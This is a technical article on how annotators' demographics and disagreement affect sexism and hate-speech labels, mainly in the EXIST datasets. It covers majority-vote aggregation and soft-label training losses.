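Black annotators in Africa were less likely to call a tweet sexist than white Europeans of the same age, gender and education, with an odds ratio of about 0.31. This fits the raw rates, in which Black annotators were at the bottom of the range. Mohammadi and colleagues cite Tahaei and Bergler's paper to support the idea that Black annotators are more sensitive to sexism, but the rates in that paper suggest the opposite.

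Even this difference may be partly due to language. All 35 Black annotators labelled English tweets, and Tahaei and Bergler report the same rate, 41%, for Black annotators as for English tweets overall. The model includes a language effect but estimates it from only two languages.

Mohammadi and colleagues interpret the positive coefficient as a sign that Black women, who experience racism and sexism together, may recognise more sexism. The analysis includes no Black annotators from the United States or Europe, so the EXIST data can't be used to test whether this is true of Black women there, though it may well be.

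### How much demographics explain

According to the abstract of the 2025 paper, demographics account for 8% of the variance in labels. Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) cite this figure as a reason to group annotators by behaviour instead. The figure comes from the sizes of the random effects and can be reproduced with a short calculation.

| Source of variance | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
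| Tweet | 33.72 | 78.7% |
| Annotator | 5.54 | 12.9% |
| Language | 0.30 | 0.7% |
| Logistic residual | 3.29 | 7.7% |
| Total | 42.85 | 100% |

The first three sources add up to 92.3%, the same figure that Mohammadi and colleagues report as the intraclass correlation (the share of variance due to the random effects). They attribute most of this share to tweets, and the remaining 8% of the variance to "demographic variables and residual error". Their abstract and conclusion leave out residual error and attribute the 8% to demographics alone.

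This variance is all residual. Logistic regression assumes that some randomness remains even when the tweet and the annotator are known, and it fixes the variance of that randomness at π²/3, or about 3.29, for every dataset. The fixed effects, which include the demographics, don't enter this calculation, so the value would be the same whether demographics determined every vote or had no effect.

The variance across annotators of xⱼβ, the demographic part of the prediction, would measure the influence of demographics. A rough estimate comes from adding up the coefficients for each profile in the table of annotator profiles and taking the variance over all annotators. The result is about 0.22, or 0.5% of the total variance. This is probably too high, because random error in the coefficients inflates it, and about half of it comes from the 40 annotators in Africa.

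Demographics account for a small share of total variance partly because tweets differ so much from one another. A fairer measure is their share of the variance between annotators, which is about 4% (0.22 out of 5.76). An annotator one standard deviation stricter than average, for reasons unrelated to the recorded traits, has about ten times the odds of calling a given tweet sexist that an average annotator has. The estimated odds ratio for being a woman is 1.06.

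These percentages are less exact than they look. If tweets accounted for 79% of the variance, two annotators on the same panel would agree on about 79% of tweets, but they agree on only about 68%. (For answers split roughly evenly, the expected agreement is ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, where ρ is the share of variance that the two annotators have in common. Both figures are 79% by coincidence.) The gap may arise because the researchers gave more weight to votes from rare groups to correct for imbalance. Counting one vote several times makes opinion about a tweet look more uniform than it is. If the tweet effect is smaller than reported, differences between individuals would matter more than the table suggests.

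In the 2026 paper, Mohammadi and colleagues also ran an analysis that does not depend on the regression. They sorted the annotators of the English tweets into three clusters using only their labelling behaviour: how often they answered "sexist", how often they agreed with the panel's majority and how evenly they divided their answers. On average, members of the three clusters called 22%, 44% and 64% of tweets sexist. None of the traits tested (gender, age, ethnicity, education and country) significantly predicted an annotator's cluster. Cramér's V, which runs from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, was below 0.07 for gender and age and reached 0.13 for ethnicity.

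Sorting annotators into three clusters discards detail, so the test could miss a shift of a few points, but it would have detected a large one. Knowing that an EXIST annotator is a 50-year-old woman gives almost no information about whether she labels a fifth or two thirds of tweets as sexist.

### Women and men

One would most expect labels to differ by gender, and a gender difference is also the easiest to detect in the EXIST panels. The English panels contain 174 women and 174 men. Individual rates vary by 16 points, so the difference between the women's and men's averages has a standard error of about 1.7 points, and a gap of 5 points would almost certainly have shown up.

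Averages could hide disagreement about which tweets are sexist. Mohammadi and colleagues compared the majority label among the three women on each panel with the majority label among the three men. The two matched on 74% of tweets, which they take as a sign of consistency between the genders. Whether 74% is high depends on how often two groups of three would agree if gender made no difference. Suppose the six panel members are interchangeable, their kappa is 0.37, and the share of people who would call a tweet sexist follows a beta distribution across tweets. Two random halves of the panel would then reach the same majority about 76% of the time, so dividing a panel by gender produces hardly more disagreement than dividing it at random.

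Research on related kinds of text also mostly finds modest demographic effects or no significant ones. In *Analyzing the Effects of Annotator Gender Across NLP Tasks*, Biester, Sharma and colleagues looked for gender differences in several datasets, some with subjective questions such as what emotion a text expresses. They found no significant differences, according to the summary by Mohammadi and colleagues. In *P1SCO*, Cercas Curry, De Francisci Morales and Aiello (2026) report modest effects of gender, age and education on how people read the social purpose of a comment, such as giving support or showing status.

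For *Do Women Perceive Hate Differently*, Wojatzki and colleagues asked women and men to judge how hateful 400 assertions aimed at women were and whether they agreed with them. The two genders judged the extreme cases consistently. Hatefulness was closely tied to agreement, and an assertion that many people agreed with did not count as hate speech. Because participants judged hatefulness, the result applies more directly to hostile sexism than to benevolent sexism. The link with agreement also suggests how a gender gap could arise on particular posts. If more men than women agree with a claim about women's abilities, fewer men will find it hateful.

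Exceptions include a weak tendency of men to use the label "sexist" more often, in the regression by Jiang and colleagues, and a significant gender difference (p = 0.006) in a study of hate speech in five countries, described below. Taken together, the results rule out a large and general difference between women and men who do this kind of work online. They are weaker evidence about women and men in general, because people who sign up for a crowdsourcing site and accept a task about sexism may be more alike than people in general are.

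### Countries judging the same posts

Countries can only be compared properly if people in each one judge the same posts. The large datasets built this way cover hate speech and offensive language, of which sexism is only a part.

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, asked people in Australia, the United Kingdom, Singapore, the United States and South Africa to judge 1,580 English posts. Five people from each country labelled every post, and their majority became the country's label. All five countries gave the same label to 56.2% of the posts. Pairs of countries agreed on an average of 78.8% of the posts, ranging from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and the UK.

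The majority label from five annotators depends partly on which five are chosen, so the majorities from two countries would differ on some posts even if nationality had no effect. To estimate how many, the researchers drew two random groups of five from each post's 25 votes, regardless of nationality, and compared their majority labels. Over 100,000 repetitions, the two groups agreed on about 81% of posts. Majorities therefore differ on about 19% of posts when annotators are grouped at random and on 21% when they are grouped by country. Most of the disagreement between countries comes from differences between individual annotators, which would also appear within each country.

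The remaining difference is larger than chance would produce. Pairs of countries with similar cultural norms, according to an established index, agreed more often (r = −0.66 between cultural distance and agreement). Agreement was also lower on posts that the researchers had collected from outside the United States (76.2%) than on posts from an existing, mostly American dataset (80.5%). The posts from outside the United States often mention local groups or use local slang, and readers who don't know a word can't recognise it as an insult.

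Singapore's labels differed most from those of the other countries, but either the country or the recruitment site could be responsible. The researchers recruited Australian, British and South African annotators through Prolific, Americans through Mechanical Turk and Singaporeans through Tictag. Annotators in Singapore and South Africa also agreed less among themselves (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.34 and 0.35, compared with 0.46 in the United States). Low agreement within a country makes its majority labels less stable, which lowers their agreement with other countries' labels whether or not the cultures differ.

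For *D3CODE*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2024) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions, how offensive they found English comments. At least three people from every region rated each of the 4,554 comments. The researchers then compared agreement within each region with agreement between that region and the others.

| Region | Agreement within the region | Agreement with other regions |
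|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| North America | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Western Europe | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Arab culture | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Latin America | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Oceania | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Indian cultural sphere | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Sinosphere | 0.09 | 0.09 |

In most regions, annotators agreed with each other slightly more than with annotators from other regions, and for several regions the difference is statistically significant. All the agreement values are low, partly because the researchers chose half of the comments for being contested. Grouping annotators by moral values instead of region produced one group that agreed more than any region did (0.18) and another that agreed less than any region did (0.07).

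Comments that mention a gender, a sexual orientation or a religion divided the regions most. The regional majorities split four to four on one comment that complains about transgender athletes and says "This is what feminism gets you". Arab countries, Latin America, North America and Oceania found it offensive, while Western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa, the Indian cultural sphere and the Sinosphere did not. This grouping has no obvious cultural explanation, and the researchers picked the comment out as one of the most divisive. With as few as three votes per region, one person can reverse a region's label, and some of the thousands of contested comments will split four to four by chance.

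Groups in the study also differed in how often they said they did not understand a comment. Women said so more often than men (5% against 3% of the time), people over 50 more often than younger people, and people in North America, Western Europe and Oceania more often than those elsewhere. It seems unlikely that native English speakers understood less. They may have been more willing to admit confusion, or better able to tell that something was missing. In EXIST, annotators had to answer yes or no even when they were unsure, and groups may differ in which answer they chose.

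Fewer studies compare countries directly on sexism itself. Tahaei and Bergler mention a 2021 survey in which people in eight countries differed significantly in how harmful they considered sexually explicit language, which only partly overlaps with sexism. They also cite Almanea and Poesio (2022), who found that labels for misogyny and sexism in ArMIS, a collection of Arabic tweets, correlated with the annotators' religion. EXIST does not record religion, so where religion and country are correlated, an analysis of EXIST could mistake an effect of religion for an effect of country.

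Recent datasets from several countries do not fill the gap, because the researchers wanted local people to label local comments. In *GENDIS* (Koch, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), three people each in India, Kenya and Nigeria labelled YouTube comments from channels in their own country. They first recorded whether a comment referred to gender, and then whether the reference was negative, positive or neutral. On the first question, agreement (alpha) was 0.80 in India, 0.79 in Kenya and 0.54 in Nigeria. On the second, 19% of the Nigerian comments about gender had no majority label, either because all three annotators gave different answers or because too few answered, compared with 1% in India.

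Nigerians may disagree more about gender than Indians do. The Nigerian comments may be harder to classify, since they mix English with Pidgin, Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo and use ambiguous phrases such as "man must hustle". One of the three annotators may also have understood the guidelines differently. Koch and colleagues favour ambiguity as the explanation, and their examples support it, but the study's design doesn't rule out the others.

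With panels this small, differences between individual annotators easily exceed differences between countries. In *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), which covers Arabic comments in three dialects, the three annotators for one dialect labeled between 33% and 55% of the same comments sexist. That 22-point range is nearly twice the gap between Poland and Italy in EXIST.

### Small averages, large gaps

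There are three reasons why labels could still differ greatly by gender, age or country on some posts, even though the average difference is near zero.

A gender gap on one kind of tweet can cancel out an opposite gap on another. Suppose women are 20 points more likely than men to object to jokes about housework, and men are 20 points more likely than women to object to crude sexual language. If the dataset contains equal numbers of these two kinds of tweet, women and men will object at the same overall rate. A regression with one coefficient for gender will then correctly estimate an average effect of zero. Finding the two gaps requires a separate gender effect for each kind of tweet.

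A gap on only a few posts also has little effect on overall rates. If women's flagging rate were 30 points higher than men's on a tenth of the tweets and the same on the rest, their overall rate would be only 3 points higher. With a standard error of 1.7 points, a comparison of the English panels could easily miss that difference.

When one group of annotators is generally stricter than another, their labels differ mainly on contested posts. For example, the odds ratio for Black annotators in Africa is 0.31. If 98% of the comparison group would call a tweet sexist, the model predicts that 94% of these annotators would too. If 50% of the comparison group would, it predicts 24%. The difference averaged over all tweets is only about 7 points because most tweets are clear-cut under the model.

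The published EXIST votes can be used to test for gender differences that averages can miss. A panel of three women and three men can split 3–3 in 20 ways, two of which put all the women on one side and all the men on the other. If gender played no part, 10% of evenly split tweets would divide along gender lines. A clearly higher share would show that gender matters on some contested tweets, even if women and men call the same number of tweets sexist overall. Similarly, if age played no part, the two dissenters in a 4–2 split would come from the same age band 20% of the time.

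Such counts can show that gaps exist but can't identify the tweets that have them. A tweet on which all three women disagree with all three men may be among the 10% that chance produces. A researcher would need labels from about 95 women and 95 men to be reasonably sure of detecting a gap on a single tweet that 60% of women and 40% of men would call sexist, and EXIST has only three of each. Researchers can partly make up for this by pooling tweets on the same topic, such as those found with the same search term. Pooling by the type of sexism would be less reliable, because only annotators who had already answered "yes" recorded a type.

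## What a majority vote discards

Counting how often panels split along gender lines requires the individual votes. Many datasets publish only the majority label, which doesn't show how large the majority was or who voted against it.

### From six votes to one label

EXIST requires at least four votes out of six for a label, so a 4–2 vote produces the same label as a unanimous one. Mohammadi and colleagues (2026) report that annotators of English tweets agreed with their panel's majority 84.7% of the time on average. The annotator who agreed least often did so only 43.5% of the time, so the majority labels contradict more than half of that person's votes.

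The hard evaluation compares systems' outputs with the majority labels, so it excludes tweets on which annotators split 3–3. Readers can calculate the number of ties from the label counts that Plaza and colleagues published.

| Partition | "Not sexist" | "Sexist" | Tied | Share tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 3,367 | 2,697 | 856 | 12.4% |
| Development | 479 | 455 | 104 | 10.0% |
| Test | 980 | 827 | 269 | 13.0% |
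| All | 4,826 | 3,979 | 1,229 | 12.2% |

Ties are equally common in the two languages. A developer who trains on majority labels must either break the 856 training ties by some other rule or drop them and their 5,136 votes. Plaza and colleagues kept the same threshold and treatment of ties in the 2025 edition.

A majority vote discards more on the question about the author's intention. A tweet gets an intention label only if at least three annotators chose the same intention. If the vote is 4–2 for "sexist", only the four who voted "sexist" see this question, and they may split 2–2 between "direct" and "judgemental". A majority labelled 3,979 tweets sexist, but only 3,163 tweets have an intention label, so at least 816 of the tweets with a "sexist" majority (21%) have no agreed intention.

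The organisers also estimated how much information the majority labels lose. They took a hypothetical system that gets every majority label right and scored it against the full distribution of votes. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the score for calling every tweet sexist, the system scored 0.69.

### Who happens to be on the panel

Suppose women call a certain post sexist with probability 0.7 and men with probability 0.4, and annotators vote independently. With two women and one man, the majority label is "sexist" if both women vote that way (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49) or if exactly one woman and the man do (0.42 × 0.4 = 0.17), for a total probability of 0.66. The other rows are calculated the same way, and the last one uses EXIST's panel and threshold.

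| Panel | "Sexist" | Tie | "Not sexist" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three men | 0.35 | – | 0.65 |
| Two men, one woman | 0.50 | – | 0.50 |
| One man, two women | 0.66 | – | 0.34 |
| Three women | 0.78 | – | 0.22 |
| Three men, three women | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.24 |

Replacing three men with three women more than doubles the chance that the post gets the label "sexist", and the published label doesn't show which panel voted. EXIST avoids this problem by balancing every panel, but a balanced panel would still tie on this post about a third of the time, which would exclude the post from the hard evaluation. The 30-point gap is invented. The average gender gap in EXIST is close to zero, but some individual posts may have gaps this large.

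Some datasets used the same gender-unbalanced panel for every post. Two women and one man labelled *Let-Mi* (2021), a collection of Levantine Arabic tweets for detecting misogyny, and *SWSR* (2021), a Chinese sexism dataset, also used two women and one man. In Let-Mi, the two women agreed with each other slightly more (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86) than either did with the man (0.82 and 0.81). The researchers partly attribute the disagreements to gender, noting that the women were more sensitive to violent threats. With only one man on the panel, the difference could just as well be personal. A majority vote discards his label whenever the two women agree on a different one.

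### When dissent averages out

A larger panel reduces the effect of chance in selecting annotators, but it doesn't correct for an unbalanced pool. If women make up a share *w* of the pool in the example above, the share of the pool that would call the post sexist is 0.7*w* + 0.4(1 − *w*), which is more than half only if over a third of the pool are women.

In a pool that is one-fifth women, 46% of annotators would call the post sexist. Larger panels are more likely to overrule the women's view. A random panel of three would label the post sexist 44% of the time, a panel of 101 about 21% of the time, and a panel of 1,001 less than 1% of the time.

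A majority vote systematically overrules a group of annotators when its members dissent in the same direction on the same kind of post and are too few to form a majority. Dissent without such a pattern averages out. An annotator who misreads one tweet and is unusually lenient about the next is outvoted both times, but no particular kind of post ends up with the wrong label as a result. If a group calls one kind of post sexist more often than the majority does and another kind less often, the differences may cancel out in the overall share of sexist posts, but the labels for both kinds still go against the group.

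A small group may have no members on the panel that labels a post. If a group makes up 10% of the annotator pool, 73% of random three-person panels have no member from it, and fewer than 3% have the two members needed to decide the label. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a method for separating careless votes from group dissent. On simulated data, the method needed more votes per post to estimate the opinions of smaller groups.

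Sometimes the outvoted annotators understand a post better than the majority does. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) mentions coded language that only members of the targeted group recognise. The other annotators miss the insult and vote "harmless", and their votes count just as much. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026), a study of a hate speech dataset, cites a similar argument that the majority may be systematically wrong when the people a statement targets are a minority of the annotators. Women are often at least half of the annotators in sexism datasets, so the argument applies mainly to posts about smaller groups, such as Muslim women or lesbians.

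*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of annotation research, argues more broadly that majority vote typically defaults to a Western, White, male perspective. The gender part of this claim doesn't fit the main sexism datasets, because all the EDOS annotators were women, as were half of those on every EXIST tweet panel. Dissent also doesn't always follow group lines. *Are we chasing ghosts?* tested every possible way of dividing annotators into groups and found some polarisation that none of the divisions could explain.

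### Whose views the labels represent

*On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) tested whether majority labels represent all annotators equally well. It calculated Cohen's kappa between each annotator's votes and the majority labels in three datasets, covering hate speech, sentiment and six emotions.

For joy, the majority label agreed with most annotators about equally well. For disgust, its agreement with 27 of the 82 annotators was below a kappa of 0.3, and agreement was similarly low for more than 450 of the 1,481 people who labelled sentiment. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that some of these people may have been careless or misunderstood the task. The scores are also inflated because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority label, especially with only three or four votes per text.

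They then compared demographic groups using only the sentiment data, because it included the annotators' backgrounds. Agreement with the majority label averaged a kappa of 0.42 for White annotators and 0.37 for Black annotators, a significant difference (p = 0.03). Differences by gender and political affiliation were not significant.

The racial gap is small compared with the variation within each group, where the standard deviation was about 0.26. If kappa is roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen White annotator would agree with the majority more than a randomly chosen Black annotator about 55% of the time. The p-value may also be too low. The published test statistic implies 2,390 observations, far more than the number of annotators, so some people may have been counted more than once. The study is good evidence that majority labels fit some individuals poorly, but weaker evidence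 about groups. None of its evidence concerns hate speech or sexism.

### What the losing votes contain

In *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024) gave each post in EDOS and in part of the GESIS collection the label that the *fewest* annotators had chosen. They compared these labels with the majority labels and, for EDOS, with the expert labels.

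One EDOS comment jokes that a woman who drove into a garage door shows that women are "quite good at stunt work". The majority of annotators labelled it a descriptive attack, while the dissenter labelled it a backhanded compliment. Five of the less obvious or more harmful types of sexism, including backhanded compliments, threats and dehumanising attacks, made up 26% of the minority labels but 11% of the majority labels and 12% of the expert labels. The differences are much smaller in the paper's test data.

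Pandya and colleagues conclude that dissenters often recognise subtle sexism that others miss. That may be true, but picking the least popular label would favour rare types of sexism even if annotators chose types at random, because a rare type seldom gets two of three votes.

In the GESIS data, a majority vote overrules annotators who saw no sexism almost as often as those who saw it. Annotators were unanimous on 66% of the posts, and using the minority label reverses the answer on the other 34%. This switch raised the share of posts labelled sexist only from 31.5% to 34.3%, so about 18% of all posts must have changed to "sexist" and about 16% to "not sexist".

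An expert also reviewed 100 contested posts from each dataset and judged 69% of the disagreements in the GESIS data and 76% of those in EDOS to be valid. A disagreement counted as valid if someone could reasonably justify the minority label. This is a generous standard, because the annotator may not have had that justification in mind.

### Close votes and classifier performance

Classifiers are also wrong most often on posts with close votes. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) asked Mechanical Turk workers in the US to judge whether tweets were offensive, collecting five votes on each of 10,753 English tweets about Covid-19, the US election and Black Lives Matter. The researchers deliberately included many ambiguous tweets and excluded workers who did badly on clear ones.

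They then trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on different parts of the data and tested it separately on tweets with unanimous, 4–1 and 3–2 votes. For comparison, they collected five new votes on each of 1,173 test tweets from OffensEval 2020, a competition on offensive language, and rescored 81 of the submitted runs. The scores are F1 scores, which balance missed posts against false alarms and have a maximum of 1.

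| Vote on the test tweet | BERT, trained on 5–0 and 4–1 tweets | OffensEval runs, average |
|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0.860 | 0.915 |
| 4–1 | 0.768 | 0.817 |
| 3–2 | 0.574 | 0.656 |

Part of this fall comes from the labels rather than the classifiers. If 60% of people would call a tweet offensive, a majority of a new panel of five would call it offensive only 68% of the time. A classifier that always predicted what most people would say would therefore disagree with the recorded label on about a third of such tweets.

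Labels decided by a 3–2 vote still contain information. A model trained on 900 such tweets scored 0.639, compared with 0.505 when trained on the same tweets with random labels. Adding these tweets to a training set of clearer ones lowered the score slightly, from 0.755 to 0.745. A developer who only wants to predict majority labels may therefore benefit from leaving close votes out of training, but leaving them out of the test set would hide the model's weakest results.

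Annotators agreed unanimously on about 76% of the OffensEval tweets and split 3–2 on only 10%, which Leonardelli and colleagues believe helps to explain the competition's high scores. They estimate that annotators would split 3–2 on 12% of the tweets in their own unfiltered collection, so OffensEval's mix may be fairly natural. Its scores could accurately measure performance on ordinary tweets but be a poor measure of performance on contested ones. In EXIST's hard evaluation, the 13% of test tweets on which annotators tied can't lower any system's score.

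### Scores when every annotator counts

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, compared classifiers with the views of individual annotators instead of the majority label. Because people sometimes contradict themselves, the researchers first estimated each annotator's *primary label*, the answer that person would give most often if asked repeatedly. For a yes-or-no question, the correction is:

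p* = (p − e) / (1 − 2e)

Here p is the observed share of "yes" votes, e is the probability that a vote differs from the annotator's primary label, and p* is the share of annotators whose primary label is "yes". Suppose six out of ten annotators call a comment toxic. In a large dataset of online comments from Jigsaw, a Google unit, annotators who rated such a comment twice contradicted themselves 29% of the time, which makes e about 18%. The corrected share, p*, is then 65%. Opinion is less evenly divided than the votes, but about a third of people would still disagree with the majority.

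Gordon and colleagues calculated the score of an ideal classifier that always gives the majority label. It would score 100% by the usual method.

| Task | Score against primary labels |
|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 0.73 (ROC AUC) |
| Credibility of articles | 62.6% accuracy |
| Adult content on web pages | 79.5% accuracy |
| Objects in images | 91.1% accuracy |
| Meanings of ambiguous words | 99.7% accuracy |

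ROC AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random toxic example above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. A real toxicity model fell from 0.973 to 0.726, almost exactly the ideal classifier's score. By this measure, a better model could hardly have improved on it, because the remaining errors came from disagreement among people. The exact ceiling is uncertain, because in a check on 577 comments that the same people had rated at least three times, the researchers' correction closed only 27% of the gap in accuracy between the raw votes and the best available estimate of people's primary labels.

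An average score can also hide that the same people disagree with the model every time. Suppose a test set has 1,000 posts, 100 of which are jokes that most women find sexist and most men do not. If men outnumber women on the panels, the majority vote will usually label these jokes "not sexist". If it does so for all 100, a model that matches those labels but makes 50 mistakes on the other 900 posts, where women and men agree, scores 95%. Scored against the majority view among women, the same model gets 85% overall and 0% on the jokes.

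In EXIST, the majority labels of women and men differ hardly more than those of random halves of a panel, so a system with a high score is unlikely to disagree with women in general. It could still disagree with them on a particular topic, and research on related tasks suggests that such patterns are common. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) modelled different groups' judgements and found that most demographic groups consider unsafe some content that the majority labelled safe. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI describes a system by Gordon and colleagues that lets moderators choose whose views count. In a test, the panels that moderators chose changed 14% of decisions about toxicity.

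### When a majority label is good enough

Majority vote is effective against careless votes. Suppose a post has a clear answer and each annotator independently gets it right 80% of the time. A majority of three is right 90% of the time, and a majority of five 94%. Under EXIST's rule, six such annotators give the right label 90% of the time, tie 8% and give the wrong label only 2%. Dropping ties is a sensible way to remove unreliable labels if disagreement comes from mistakes, but if it comes from differences of opinion, the rule removes the posts on which opinion is most divided.

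Majority voting can also exaggerate differences between groups. *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) simulated votes on items from two groups, where each item had a true label. With many mostly competent annotators, the gap between the groups' rates of positive labels approached the true gap, but with fewer than 15 annotators, majority voting produced a gap larger than the true one. Most sexism datasets have three to six annotators per post.

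Better instructions may matter as much as the number of votes. *Call me sexist, but* (2020), the paper behind the GESIS collection, had five annotators relabel older datasets after teaching them about different aspects of sexism. They labelled most tweets in one set previously labelled sexist as not sexist. The relabelling may have corrected careless labels, but it also used a new codebook, so a changed definition could account for some of the difference.

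The need for a decision is a stronger argument for majority labels. Gordon and colleagues point out that a platform has to keep or remove a comment even if its model predicts the spread of opinion perfectly. Following the majority displeases the fewest people, provided that the annotators resemble the platform's users. It is the best policy only if leaving up a sexist post does as much harm as removing a harmless one. If it does twice as much, the platform should remove a post once more than a third of people consider it sexist. Pandya and colleagues likewise suggest that a live stream with no tolerance for sexism needs a different rule from a large social network. A developer can't apply a one-third threshold to a dataset that contains only majority labels.

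Majority labels are also convenient, since standard training methods and scores are designed for one answer per post. Collecting three votes instead of six saves money, but deleting votes already cast saves almost nothing. Privacy is a better reason for withholding some of the data. Leonardelli and colleagues left out annotator identifiers to prevent profiling, and Prabhakaran and colleagues recommend releasing demographic details only when researchers can do so responsibly. Publishing the number of votes for each answer would avoid most of this risk and still show how close the vote was.

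## How soft labels are built and trained on

A classifier trained on soft labels learns to predict how annotators divide. It can also learn from tied posts.

### From votes to shares

If *n* annotators label a post and *n*(*c*) of them choose answer *c*, the soft label for *c* is:

p(*c*) = *n*(*c*) / *n*

For a yes-or-no question, four "sexist" votes out of six give 0.67 for "sexist" and 0.33 for "not sexist".

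The same formula applies to the question about the author's intention, with "not sexist" as one of the possible answers. *BioSentinel at EXIST 2026* (Munisamy, Raguveer and Kuila, 2026) gives the example of a meme with four votes for "direct", one for "judgemental" and one for "not sexist". Its soft label is 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17. Before rounding, the shares sum to one because each annotator gives exactly one answer.

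Annotators may choose more than one type of sexism for a post, so the shares of annotators choosing each label can sum to more than one. Suppose two of six annotators see no sexism, the other four all choose stereotyping, and three of those four also choose objectification. The shares are 2/6, 4/6 and 3/6, which add up to 1.5. Each share is a separate yes-or-no proportion. Rescaling them to sum to one would turn 4/6 into 4/9 and train the model as if fewer than half the annotators had chosen stereotyping.

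The share of "not sexist" votes is the same for all three questions, and some systems build this into their predictions. The system in *AI Wizards at EXIST 2026* predicts the probability that an annotator calls a meme sexist, then multiplies it by the probability that an annotator who does so chooses "direct". For the meme above, the correct values are 5/6 × 4/5 = 4/6.

Soft labels also preserve answers that often lose the majority vote. Arampatzis, Perifanis and colleagues (2025), in *DUTH at EXIST 2025*, counted the individual votes on intention for the EXIST training tweets. Nowakowski, Calogiuri and colleagues (2025), in *GrootWatch at EXIST 2025*, give the percentage of tweets with each majority label. One can compare the two distributions.

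| Intention | Share of individual votes | Share of majority labels |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 48% | 61% |
| Judgemental | 27% | 18% |
| Reported | 25% | 22% |

Annotators often choose "judgemental" when too few others on the panel agree for it to become the majority label. It therefore appears a third less often in training data built from majority labels than in the annotators' own answers.

### The loss on a 4–2 post

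A loss function measures how far a model's prediction is from the target, and training adjusts the model to reduce it. The usual choice is cross-entropy, where q(*c*) is the model's predicted probability for answer *c*:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(*c*) log₂ q(*c*)

If four of six annotators call a post sexist, the hard target is 1 for "sexist" and 0 for "not sexist", and the soft target is 2/3 for "sexist" and 1/3 for "not sexist". If *q* is the predicted probability of "sexist", the hard loss is −log₂ *q* and the soft loss is −⅔ log₂ *q* − ⅓ log₂(1 − *q*).

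| Predicted probability of "sexist" | Hard loss | Soft loss | KL divergence from the soft target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.15 | 1.21 | 0.29 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 2.22 | 1.31 |

The hard loss keeps falling as the prediction approaches 1, so training pushes the model towards certainty about a post the annotators disagreed on. The soft loss is lowest at 0.67, so training with it lowers a prediction of 0.90, which the hard loss would raise.

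Even a perfect prediction has a soft loss of 0.92, because the votes themselves are divided. Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence subtracts this unavoidable part:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(*c*) log₂ (p(*c*) / q(*c*)) = H(p, q) − H(p, p)

KL divergence is soft cross-entropy minus the entropy of the soft label. That entropy depends only on the annotators' votes, so the two losses train a model in the same way. KL divergence is easier to interpret because a perfect prediction scores zero.

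Some teams, including Pan, Bernal-Beltrán and colleagues (2025) in *UMUTeam at EXIST 2025*, use squared error instead of cross-entropy. Squared error is also lowest at 0.67, but it penalises confident mistakes less because it cannot exceed 1 for a single probability, while cross-entropy has no upper limit.

Majority labels also distort what a model learns from many similar posts. If two thirds of people would call each post sexist, random panels of six would give 68% of the posts the majority label "sexist" and 10% "not sexist", and would tie on 22%. Dropping the ties leaves 87% of the labels as "sexist", so a model trained on them learns to predict 0.87. The vote shares average 0.67, which is the right prediction if the goal is to estimate how people would vote.

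### Other ways to use the votes

A developer can repeat each post once per vote. The 4–2 post then appears four times with the label "sexist" and twice with "not sexist". The average hard loss over the six copies equals the soft loss above. Training takes longer, and posts with more votes count for more unless the developer corrects for this. But each copy can include information about the annotator who cast the vote, which some of the models of individual annotators described below require.

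Another option is to train on both kinds of label. In *Beyond Black & White*, Fornaciari, Plank and colleagues (2021) kept the standard training on single labels and also trained the same network to predict soft labels as a second task. They tried several loss functions for the second task and report significantly better performance than with standard training across several language tasks. They attribute this to the second task reducing the penalty for errors on ambiguous items, which makes the model less likely to overfit (fit the quirks of its training data).

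Munisamy and colleagues combine the two losses on a single output, weighting KL divergence at 0.7 and hard cross-entropy at 0.3. Apart from the extra weight they give to rare answers, this is equivalent to training on a weighted average of the soft and hard labels. For the 4–2 post, the target for the majority answer would be 0.7 × 0.67 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.77.

Other methods change the target. Label smoothing takes a little probability from the winning label and spreads it over all the labels, by the same amount for every post. Adding one imaginary vote for each answer pulls the targets from small panels towards an even split. This is reasonable because a unanimous panel of six is weak evidence that everyone would agree. If 90% of people would call a post sexist, all six panel members will still choose that label 53% of the time. A softmax turns numbers into probabilities by raising *e* to the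 power of each one and dividing by the sum of the results. Applying it to vote counts gives very different targets from applying it to vote shares.

| Target for "sexist" | 3–3 | 4–2 | 5–1 | 6–0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Label smoothing (10%) | none | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Vote share | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 1 |
| Vote share with one added vote per answer | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
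| Softmax over vote counts | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| Softmax over vote shares | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.73 |

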